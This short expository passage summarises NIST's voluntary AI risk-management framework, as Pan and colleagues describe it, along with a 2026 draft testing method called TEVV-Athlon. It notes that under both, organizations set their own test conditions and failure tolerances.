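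In the United States, NIST's guidance on AI risk is voluntary. Pan and colleagues describe its framework as having four parts: assigning responsibility for the system and for changes to it, mapping the setting in which it will operate, measuring its performance before and after launch, and reducing the risks that the measurements reveal. In 2026, NIST also published a first draft of a testing method called TEVV-Athlon, in which an organization states what it wants to learn, builds tests that fit its own setting, runs them, and questions whether the results support its conclusions. Under both the framework and the draft, the organization decides which conditions to test and how many failures to accept.
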